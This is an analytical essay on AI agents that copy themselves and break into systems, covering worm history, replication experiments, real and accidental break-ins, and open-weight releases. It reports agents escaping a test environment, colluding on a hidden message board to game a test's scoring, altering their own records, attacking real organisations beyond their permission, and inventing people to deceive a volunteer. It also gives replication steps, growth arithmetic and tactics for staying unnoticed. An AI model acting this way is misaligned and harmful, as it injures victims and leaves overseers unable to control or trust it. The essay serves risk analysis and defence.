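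No worm has come near causing a global catastrophe, but that is partly due to luck in who wrote them. Moore and colleagues thought Slammer would probably have been far worse if it had carried destructive instructions. NotPetya is a better test, because in June 2017 it permanently scrambled data at companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The companies were badly hurt, but they rebuilt their systems and carried on, so even a destructive worm seems to be a long way from threatening humanity.

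### What changes if the program can adapt

Of the limits on worms, their fixed method is the one that would most clearly not hold for a capable AI agent. In 1988, programmers at Berkeley and MIT took the Morris worm apart within two days, while the worm kept doing what Morris had written. Conficker got a better way to receive orders only when its creators wrote one. A capable agent could look for another way in when a repair closed the first, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had already used a previously unknown flaw to escape its sandbox. A repair would then stop one method of attack but not necessarily the agent. Repairs would still help, since finding each new method takes the agent time and may expose it, and defenders can use AI to find flaws too.

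An agent could also correct its author's mistakes. If it noticed that its copies were crashing the machines they ran on, it could run fewer of them. This would have spared the machines at Utah, but it would also have removed the symptom that led administrators to the worm. Moore and colleagues similarly pointed out that if Slammer had stopped searching after ten minutes, it could have lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines, and identifying the attack might have taken hours or days. An agent could adopt this tactic even if its author hadn't thought of it.

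These worms were also limited by having no goal, but an AI agent would get one from whoever launched it. Most of the disruption from Morris's worm, Welchia and Slammer was a side effect of copying. An agent told to cause harm could choose its targets, and might copy itself only to stay running. But a goal could also make an agent less persistent than Conficker, because the agent might stop when it judged its task complete.

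Computer worms have not caused a catastrophe, but that record doesn't show that anything would prevent one. Even an agent that could adapt would still need laboratories or human helpers to kill people on a large scale.

Unlike worms, agents are also limited by their size. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, Slammer could in principle send more than 30,000 copies of itself every second. Sending a large model's terabyte of weights over the same connection would take about 22 hours, and the receiving machine would have to be powerful enough to run the model. Some experimental worms now carry a language model, but such a worm spreads much more slowly than Slammer unless the model is very small. An agent that rents its model avoids this problem, since an OpenClaw agent's files are smaller than Nimda, a 60-kilobyte worm from 2001. But unlike Nimda, such an agent depends on the company that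 runs its model.

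## Experiments with AI that copies itself, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent can operate without the company that runs its model only if each new copy includes its own model. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), divides this job into four steps. The agent has to find another computer, gain the ability to run programs there, get a model working on unfamiliar hardware, and start the new copy on the same job.

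Several teams have tested how much of this an AI can do. Nearly all their experiments begin with a person telling an agent to copy itself, so they are better evidence about deliberate launches than about accidents.

### Copying on request

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University built agents from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and told them to replicate. An agent succeeded if it got a separate copy of itself running. Gadget Review's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* reports success rates of 50% to 90%. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models and seen little danger. The Fudan team concluded that AI had already crossed a "red line" named in many safety statements.

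That conclusion was too strong. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, points out that the team ran few trials and that the task was mostly simple file copying, over about 30 steps. The agents didn't have to break into anything or earn money, and nobody tried to stop them. Still, the critique accepts that the agents copied both their weights and their harness, and changed their approach when something went wrong. It also suggests that a better harness may explain why Fudan succeeded where OpenAI failed. If so, a company's test of its own model may underestimate what a determined outsider could get the model to do.

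In a larger Fudan study, published in March 2025, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. Some of these used models with only 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), small enough to run on a personal computer. The team also reported cases of systems copying themselves without an explicit instruction. This is one of the few results in this research on what models do unasked, although it comes from a laboratory set up to look for copying.

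The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested the skills an AI would need to copy itself. Its benchmark RepliBench (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of wherever they are stored, installing them on new machines, and staying there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and found that they did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving fast. The models were good at renting computers but much worse at installing themselves and keeping their access, and they struggled with the identity checks that some companies require.

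AISI warns that a model could pass every component task and still fail at replication. Small failure rates compound over many steps. If replication took ten steps and a model got each one right 90% of the time, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time, unless it could notice and fix its mistakes.

A human launcher would shorten RepliBench's list of tasks for the agent, though. Someone with open weights doesn't need the agent to steal any, and can pass the identity checks themselves. The agent would still have to install itself and persist, the tasks at which the models of early 2025 were weakest, so a launcher's help would probably not have been enough at that time.

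### Breaking in as well

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a Berkeley group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added hacking to the self-copying task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to find and exploit a security flaw to get into a machine the researchers had prepared, then start a working model there with a copy of the agent's harness and instructions.

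| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 6–19% |

According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the best success rate for Anthropic's models had been 6% a year earlier, and OpenAI's models had never succeeded. One expert told the site that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". That seems right, because self-copying programs are old and the test machines were easy to break into.

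The 81% figure is for Opus 4.6 installing Qwen, another company's model, rather than copying itself, since its own weights are on Anthropic's servers. The new agent would have had only Qwen's abilities. Someone could rent a leading model to set up the first agents, but those agents would then copy themselves at Qwen's success rate.

Palisade found that a successful copy could go on to attack another machine. Whether the number of copies grows depends on a simple product:

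new copies per copy = machines attempted before removal × success rate

The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, each copy has to attempt four machines to reach that level, and at 6% it has to attempt 17. These rates come from machines with a known kind of security hole, so each copy would need many more attempts on a well-kept network, and someone could notice any of them.

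A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test machines to "soft jelly" and pointed to the monitoring an agent would face on a real company's network. Copying a model is also easy to notice. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller Qwen model takes up about 54 gigabytes, which would take more than an hour to send to each new machine over a 100-megabit connection. Compressing the model would shorten this. A copy could instead download its weights from a public website, where the traffic might look like an ordinary hobbyist's, but the website's operators could then notice it too.

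These are good reasons to think that a careful company would catch such an agent, but they give less reason to think that others would. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, worries about a rogue AI that nobody could shut down, and that would only require enough badly monitored machines.

### The Toronto worm

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm with a language model inside it. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, wanted to know whether a worm could devise a separate attack for each machine it reached, unlike worms such as WannaCry, which carried a fixed set of attacks.

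They built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and gave each one a common security weakness. Then they released the worm on it 15 times, for seven days each time, and left it alone. On average it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of the 31.3 weaknesses it had correctly identified.)

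The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed such models as too weak for this. These models lose track of what they have tried, write faulty code, and often can identify a weakness but lack the details needed to exploit it. Guan and colleagues made up for much of this with the harness, which kept records for the model, supplied technical information when relevant, and divided the work into stages. The worm could also read published security notices, so in three cases it used flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

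Unlike an older worm, this one could keep spreading after a single flaw was patched. It could also exploit a newly announced flaw within days, while many organisations take much longer to install a patch.

Most infected machines couldn't run a model, so the worm installed one only on machines with a GPU, and copies on other machines sent their queries to those. Guan and colleagues stress that the worm had no single point whose removal would halt it. That's true once several GPU machines are infected, but defenders could still do a lot by finding those machines first, since the other copies can't plan without them.

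The worm spread from one machine to about 20 more in a week, which is around 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours. It probably spread faster than this at first and then ran short of targets. It was still far slower than Slammer, which doubled in seconds. The conditions also favored the worm, because every machine had a weakness and no administrator was repairing anything or watching the traffic.

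The researchers deliberately limited the worm, giving it no means of hiding and building in features to contain it. They also left the code and important details of the harness out of the paper. A malicious developer would have to recreate what was left out, but would have no reason to limit the worm. David Lie, a Toronto professor who wasn't directly involved, told Scientific American that the study was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

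### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Such a replicator would not need computers with good GPUs, which are expensive, fairly rare and often in data centres with professional staff. Nobody could switch it off from one central place, though it might take days to double in number.

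They tested different parts of this claim separately, and no single test covered all of it.

Researchers tested whether a useful model could run on TV boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes how they divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 boxes, which cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so each box could handle two layers and pass its results to the next. According to 华尔街见闻, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, and people had set up the system by hand.

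At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. If an agent had to write 50,000 tokens of commands and notes to install one new copy, that would take about a day and a half, even with no failed attempts. The new copy would also need 15 more boxes. A doubling time of days is therefore easy to believe, and the actual time may be longer.

Another test was whether a small model could cope with unfamiliar machines, where drivers, memory and missing software can all cause problems. An agent using a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had to install a slightly smaller Llama model on nine types of hardware, and it got the Llama model running on eight of them. This is probably the most impressive result for small models, because a worm with fixed instructions would need its author to prepare for each type in advance.

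The researchers tested the whole process on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. They planted a worm on one and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the remaining trial.

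GLM-5.2 was installing a model with only 8 billion parameters. As in Palisade's best result, the model doing the installing was far more capable than the one being installed. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, so the smaller model would presumably have been poor at continuing the replication without GLM-5.2.

The researchers also made the break-in trivial. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that they had removed some security steps. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could install and spread a model once it had access to the machines. This was reasonable to test separately, since Palisade and the Toronto group had already studied break-ins, but the "four of five" result doesn't measure the chance of success against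 real devices.

Agents built on small models could leave notes for later copies, and success at the installation step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, even though the models hadn't changed. A family of agents could apparently get better at spreading just by writing down what had worked, much as eggsyntax expected of agents that edit their own personality files.

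Zhou and Freeman estimate by extrapolation that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. This is plausible given how fast AI has progressed. But matching GLM-5.2 would mean passing the same simplified test. A model would still have to do the work at the speed a TV box allows, on devices that their owners switch off at night.

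### What a household replicator could do

华尔街见闻 gives an estimate of how large such a replicator could become. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, included more than 2 million at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 H100s, a leading AI chip. (This must assume somewhat faster boxes, because 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens a second would produce only 52,000.)

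Even a small company can rent forty chips, and the leading laboratories have vastly more. Each copy would also be slow, which matters for any task where each step depends on the last. The researchers call this kind of replicator a "digital slime mold", which seems about right, since it would be more of a permanent nuisance than a rival to humanity. A launcher who wanted power would do better with a few good machines in a data centre, though the TV boxes might suit one who mainly wanted an AI that nobody could ever get rid of.

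Even the network's persistence may be less than 华尔街见闻 claims. It reports that unplugging a box wouldn't affect the network, but if each box holds two of the model's layers, losing one would presumably stop that copy until another box took over. A replicator could keep spares, but it would then need more devices.

Slow growth would also give people time to respond. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, getting from one to 2 million would take 21 doublings, or about nine weeks, whereas the engineers who faced Slammer had minutes. But Slammer was hard to miss, and a few hundred sluggish TV boxes might go unnoticed for weeks.

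杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 警告*, reports that Anthropic's main advice was to harden systems so that agents can't spread as easily. Hardening would help most on networks with staff to do it. The makers of off-brand TV boxes seldom issue security updates, and few owners would think to install one. Conficker's long survival suggests it would be sensible to plan for some replicators that never go away.

### "Engineered to succeed"

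Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, objected that Anthropic's own software had started the agents, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines had been left accessible without a login. Nolan quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what the headline claimed.

He is right about the headline, because no small model completed the process, and right that these agents didn't escape from anyone. But two of his three complaints hardly matter for a deliberate launch, since a launcher would start the software and tell it to spread. The missing login does make the experiment less realistic, though less so for household devices than for company networks, as Mirai's success with factory-set passwords showed.

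Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) reports criticism that the company was stoking fear, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells access to closed models and the post is about the dangers of open ones. That is a reason to check the results, which other researchers can try to repeat because the main models are public, but it isn't evidence that the results are wrong. Anthropic admits in the post that the tests were simplified and that the replicator would be slow, which answers much of the criticism. Readers who saw only the headlines may well have been more frightened than they should be.

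### Able and inclined

Experiments of this kind can measure whether an AI is able to replicate, but not whether it is inclined to, because the AI is ordered to do it. According to the website Live in the Future, Palisade explicitly told its agents to replicate, and their commands ran without anyone approving them. The Toronto harness led its model from one stage of an attack to the next, and Zhou and Freeman's worm was given the task of spreading.

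This limitation is serious for accidents, because a model that can copy itself but never tries to is no more likely to escape than one that can't. It matters much less for deliberate launches, because the launcher gives the order and can remove the approval step, as the researchers did. The success rates are therefore a rough measure of what a launcher could achieve against similar machines.

They may be too high for that purpose, because real networks have defenders and an amateur would probably build a worse harness than a university team that spent months on one. They may also be too low, because the experiments left out help from people. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that people might assist an agent at any stage, either for money or because it had persuaded them. A launcher is the most obvious helper, and could complete the installation by hand or restart the agent whenever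 it failed.

Palisade's result also bears on whether models would refuse to replicate. If Opus 4.6 was explicitly ordered to break into a machine and replicate, and succeeded 81% of the time, it must have complied at least that often. One reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* had hoped that leading models' reluctance to spread would stop even someone determined to launch a rogue AI. The result is only limited evidence against that hope, because a model may comply in what looks like a laboratory exercise and refuse when the target looks real.

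Only cases in which nobody told an AI to copy itself can provide evidence about whether it is inclined to. Futurism mentions a simulated test in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down. In August 2026, Anthropic described a study in which Claude agents with conflicting tasks used self-replicating code against one another without being asked.

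The study suggests that an agent may start copying things when that helps with some other goal, especially if another agent is in the way. A reckless launcher might therefore get a replicator without asking for one, by giving a capable agent a competitive task with no one supervising it. The study doesn't show that Claude wants to spread across the internet, because the Claude agents were apparently using copying to get their tasks done, and a program that copies itself is much smaller than a model that copies its own weights.

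## Break-ins by AI agents in 2025 and 2026, ordered and not ordered

In the experiments on self-copying, the researchers knew what they had told each agent to do. An agent's instructions are harder to establish when the break-in is at a real organisation, but by autumn 2026 companies and investigators had published enough to divide the main cases into two groups. In the first, a person ordered an AI agent to break into someone else's computers. In the second, people gave an agent a different job and it broke in while trying to do it.

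### Attacks that somebody ordered

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The operators decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. Claude also made mistakes that somebody had to catch, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

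These percentages are Anthropic's own and are a poor measure of who was in control. Someone who makes five decisions and leaves thousands of steps to an agent still controls the operation if those five decisions determine the outcome. Anthropic could also stop the agent, and it closed the accounts over about ten days as it identified them. Other hackers continued to use AI in much the same way. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a campaign from December 2025 to mid-February 2026 in which hackers used both Claude Code and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies.

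In July 2026, attackers used free AI agent software against Taiwan's government. The security company Dream reported it on 12 August, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed it. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, Dream found the attackers' whole workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. The attackers had built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. In 12 waves over about four days, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employees' accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

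It is unclear how autonomous the attack was. SecureWorld's headline calls it fully autonomous, but Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, which counts it among seven related incidents, calls it "near-autonomous". A Guardian headline listed by the AI Incident Database describes it as "AI-assisted". The attack came in twelve separate waves, which would have given an operator several chances to stop it. Nobody has identified the operator, but OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that the person worked in Chinese and that Dream named no group.

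Criminals gave even more freedom to an agent meant to mine cryptocurrency. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec captured the agent's instructions that summer with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server, and published its findings on 21 October. The agent searched for AI models that their owners had left open to the internet and used them to plan its attacks. Its instructions were to find more targets, steal data and passwords, install mining software and reinfect machines that had been cleaned, for up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. If each step took ten seconds, which is only a guess, that would take more than eleven days. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) adds that the operators called the 100,000-step setting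 "Skynet", presumably after the AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The decoy never ran the agent's tools, so Symantec learned what the operators intended but not how much damage they had done. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, but these came from tens of thousands of addresses and are weak evidence of how far this one agent had spread.

For deliberate launches, the stolen models matter more than the mining. eggsyntax had relied mainly on model companies refusing to serve self-copying agents, but an agent that moves from one hijacked model to the next has no account to lose, and the victims pay for its computing. It is still only as capable as the models it finds, and the owner of each one can cut it off by securing the server. Some of the exposed servers also pass requests on to commercial models, where the company behind the model might notice, but the agent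 can then look for another server. Symantec thought none of the techniques were new, and that combining them in a single agent let less skilled people carry out a broad attack.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The best documented accident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026), people at OpenAI had chosen to test the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI can find and exploit security flaws, and to relax some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. They relied on the isolated environment to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen for the models to leave the environment, communicate with one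 another or attack another company.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had told the police about an attacker who had used an AI agent. According to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026), it emerged only on 21 July that no such person existed.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then studied about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately used a hidden message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board began on 8 July, when an agent posted a message in a shared software store after judging that it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 agents were posting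 within hours.

The most common reason the agents wrote down for joining the attack was to learn how their test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program. They had read the paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the program would disqualify obvious cheats. Early accounts said that the agents were looking for the test's answers, but the investigators found that, within four hours of the first message on the board, the agents already had a way to work out any answer. Some agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done, although the investigators rarely saw signs that they were trying to deceive people.

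Someone who deliberately launches many agents might therefore get an organisation without designing one. Aum Shinrikyo spent years recruiting and indoctrinating its scientists, whereas hundreds of agents joined this attack within days, without being told to cooperate. However, the conditions were unusually favourable to cooperation, because most of the agents ran on the same model and were taking the same test, and they communicated through storage that OpenAI provided. Agents scattered across the internet would have more difficulty finding each other.

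The investigation covered little beyond 7 to 13 July. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and the extent of the break-in. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Greenblatt says the investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In each one, testers had given Claude a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve a piece of secret text from a target machine. As is usual for such tests, Claude ran without the released models' safeguards against hacking. The testers didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. They told it that it had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open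 by mistake.

In Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents, the models differ a good deal:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it because it had the same name as the fictional one.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it found out otherwise. (This may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on.)
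- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and went on to break into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that everything was a simulation. The company changed its mind after its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real and re-ran the model. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour reckless and the reasoning biased towards finishing the task. The revised account is fairly credible, because the first was more flattering to the company. METR has also agreed to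 investigate.

The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 test runs that Anthropic initially checked. But when its researchers recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The incidents were probably rare because the situation was rare. Their rarity is therefore little reassurance about someone who deliberately launches an agent, because that person could put it in such a situation every time.

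Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August and blamed a mistake by Irregular, a testing firm in Tel Aviv. Furze reports that Anthropic's incidents trace back to the same firm. Neither Meta nor Anthropic noticed at the time. Simonnet notes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that Anthropic learned of its incidents from the review and Meta from a testing partner.

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* also reports an incident during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented several people and used them to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. It also sent messages to real people, which the institute had never seen an agent do in this way. An agent without a body would need people's help to do many kinds of harm, so this ability to deceive them may matter more than another break-in.

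In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but there is less evidence about this case. In *The Myth of the “Rogue” AI*, the pseudonymous writer Nightfire (2026), who is very hostile to OpenAI, says the agent read non-public files and wrote other files to government servers. In this account, OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) says OpenAI itself reported that its agents had got into Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their assigned tasks. So OpenAI had chosen the tasks, but nothing published suggests that anyone there chose the portal as a target.

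### Who was watching

| Event | Who set the goal | Who wanted the break-in | Who could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | The operators | The operators | The operators and Anthropic |
| Theft of Taiwan's records | The operators | The operators | The operators |
| "Skynet" mining agent | The operators | The operators | The operators; owners of hijacked models could each cut off one model |
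| Hugging Face | OpenAI | No person | OpenAI; Hugging Face on its own servers |
| Tests at Anthropic and Meta | The companies and their testing partner | No person | The same people, had they noticed |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | No person, as far as anyone knows | OpenAI, had it noticed |

The last column lists people who could stop an agent, but in the accidents they were slow to do so. Bloch (2026) credits Hugging Face's own security team with detecting and ending the intrusion. The security company CovertSwarm says OpenAI discovered the agents' message board only after the agents had overloaded the system that held it, and then revoked their credentials. Anthropic's test runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and in at least one case the company found the break-ins months later.

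People who ordered break-ins generally seem to have supervised their agents more closely than people whose agents broke in by accident. A spy who steals records wants to read them, and may need to redirect the agent when it gets stuck. A deliberate launch would mean sending an agent to attack and then leaving it unsupervised, which did not clearly happen in any of these cases.

One smaller case falls between ordered and unordered break-ins. Furze mentions an Australian man whose personal AI agent hacked his gym's website, and another gym-goer who lost a place on a waiting list. The man presumably wanted the place, but he may not have wanted a break-in. As people give agents more errands, there may be many cases in which the owner wants the result and never asks how the agent got it.

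### The argument over "rogue"

Many commentators object to calling any of these agents rogue. Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues (*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Techdirt, 2026). Higgins argues that it lets companies avoid blame, because readers blame the machine and don't ask why OpenAI had allowed its agents such free use of the internet. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said of Anthropic's agents that they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Furze agrees that none of this is rogue AI, and thinks that is a reason to worry.

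They are right that the word hides choices people made. OpenAI decided to test hacking skills with some safeguards relaxed, Anthropic didn't tell Claude which systems were off limits, and several companies used the same testing firm. These choices matter for preventing the next incident and for deciding whether a company or its staff should be held responsible for the last one.

But the agents did not do exactly what people told them. Anthropic's testers asked Claude for a piece of text in a fictional exercise and told it that it couldn't reach the internet. Those instructions alone don't easily explain why one model stopped when it learned that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real. The Hugging Face attack is also hard to reconcile with Higgins's claim that AI can't take independent actions. According to Techdirt, the agents left more than 70,000 messages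 and files on their main board in under a week without being asked to.

Part of the dispute is about whether AI agents have feelings or desires. Patel wrote a popular account of the OpenAI incident in which three "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside the company and the agents became giddy with excitement. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called it "dangerously misleading" because, he argued, agents don't feel or want anything. Seth may well be right, but a program can get out of control without having feelings, as the Morris worm did.

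If "rogue" means only dangerous and out of control, OpenAI's agents were arguably rogue for several days. The agents in Taiwan probably weren't, although they were the ones working for criminals or spies. The objection to the word would be strongest if someone had launched an AI deliberately, because a headline saying that the AI had gone rogue would help that person by leaving them out.

### What has happened so far

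*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four things that people tend to confuse: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration by an insider. An AI breaks in when it gets into a system without permission, and breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to contain it. Both have happened. Full escape would leave the AI running beyond its owners' reach, and an AI infiltrator would misuse a position of trust in an organisation. Sourbut considers the last two hypothetical but perhaps not far off.

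The cases differ in whether the agents escaped containment before breaking into other systems. OpenAI's agents did. The Claude models didn't have to, because the connection was already open. The agents that attacked Taiwan didn't have to either, because their operators had never tried to contain them.

A launcher could make most of Sourbut's second and third types unnecessary by starting an agent on open weights with full internet access. The agent would then need no skill at escaping. The launcher would only have to give up control, by losing or destroying the means of stopping the agent.

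No published case shows anyone permanently abandoning an agent they had launched. The owner of MJ Rathbun ignored the agent for days but eventually deleted it. The spies wanted information and the miners wanted coins they could use, so both had a reason to stay in touch with their agents. The "Skynet" agent comes closest, because its operators told it to continue for 100,000 steps and to reinfect machines. But they ran its tools themselves and had set a limit, and the agent depended on other people's models. Nothing in the instructions that Symantec captured suggests that they meant to abandon it.

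This evidence comes disproportionately from careless operators. The people behind "Skynet" sent their entire instructions to a decoy. According to The Record, hackers who used Hermes against Thailand's finance ministry left hundreds of their own files publicly accessible during the attack. Someone who prepared an agent carefully and then abandoned it might have gone unnoticed. Victims would also have trouble telling an abandoned agent from an ordinary criminal's, because it looks much like one whose owner checks on it once a week. Investigators might learn the difference only by arresting the owner and finding that the attacks continued.

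## Open model releases and the unilateralist's curse

Most people who wanted to launch an agent that no AI company could switch off would have to wait for someone to publish a capable model's weights, because hardly anyone can afford to train one. On 16 June 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model for almost any purpose. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and later completed every step of Anthropic's self-copying test.

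### What Z.ai gave away

According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in Palisade's self-copying test. That test was different from CAISI's, but it seems likely that by mid-June anyone could download a model with roughly that much skill.

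Some press coverage went further. The headline of Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, says that GLM-5.2 had "matched" Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The claim relied partly on a test by the security company Semgrep, which covers a single type of flaw, where a website lets users open somebody else's records. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code but well behind Semgrep's purpose-built system. In a broader test by CAISI, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, and GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible goals while an early version of Mythos reached 57%.

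CAISI also sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten attack-development tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a bad motive. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to fool, and that some just told it they wanted to protect their company. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on the stated motive than on the task, so users can often get its help by lying about their motive.

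Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that an attacker could run the model privately, train it further against particular targets, and stay invisible to any provider. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security was more sceptical, saying that many of the AI-written attacks found so far weren't very good, and that hackers wanted to use AI on a large scale but didn't yet have the skill.

The hardware is another obstacle. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights take up 744 gigabytes, and CAISI ran the model on data-centre chips, though Sivesind writes that anyone can run it on consumer-grade machines. People can compress a model further, but this usually lowers its quality. Without that compression, a launcher would probably have to rent the machines.

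### Why nobody can take it back

Four days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. Sivesind reports that the government cited a jailbreak and concerns about foreign access, and that Anthropic complied within hours. No government could have disabled GLM-5.2 for all users once people had downloaded it.

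*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) makes the same comparison between two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

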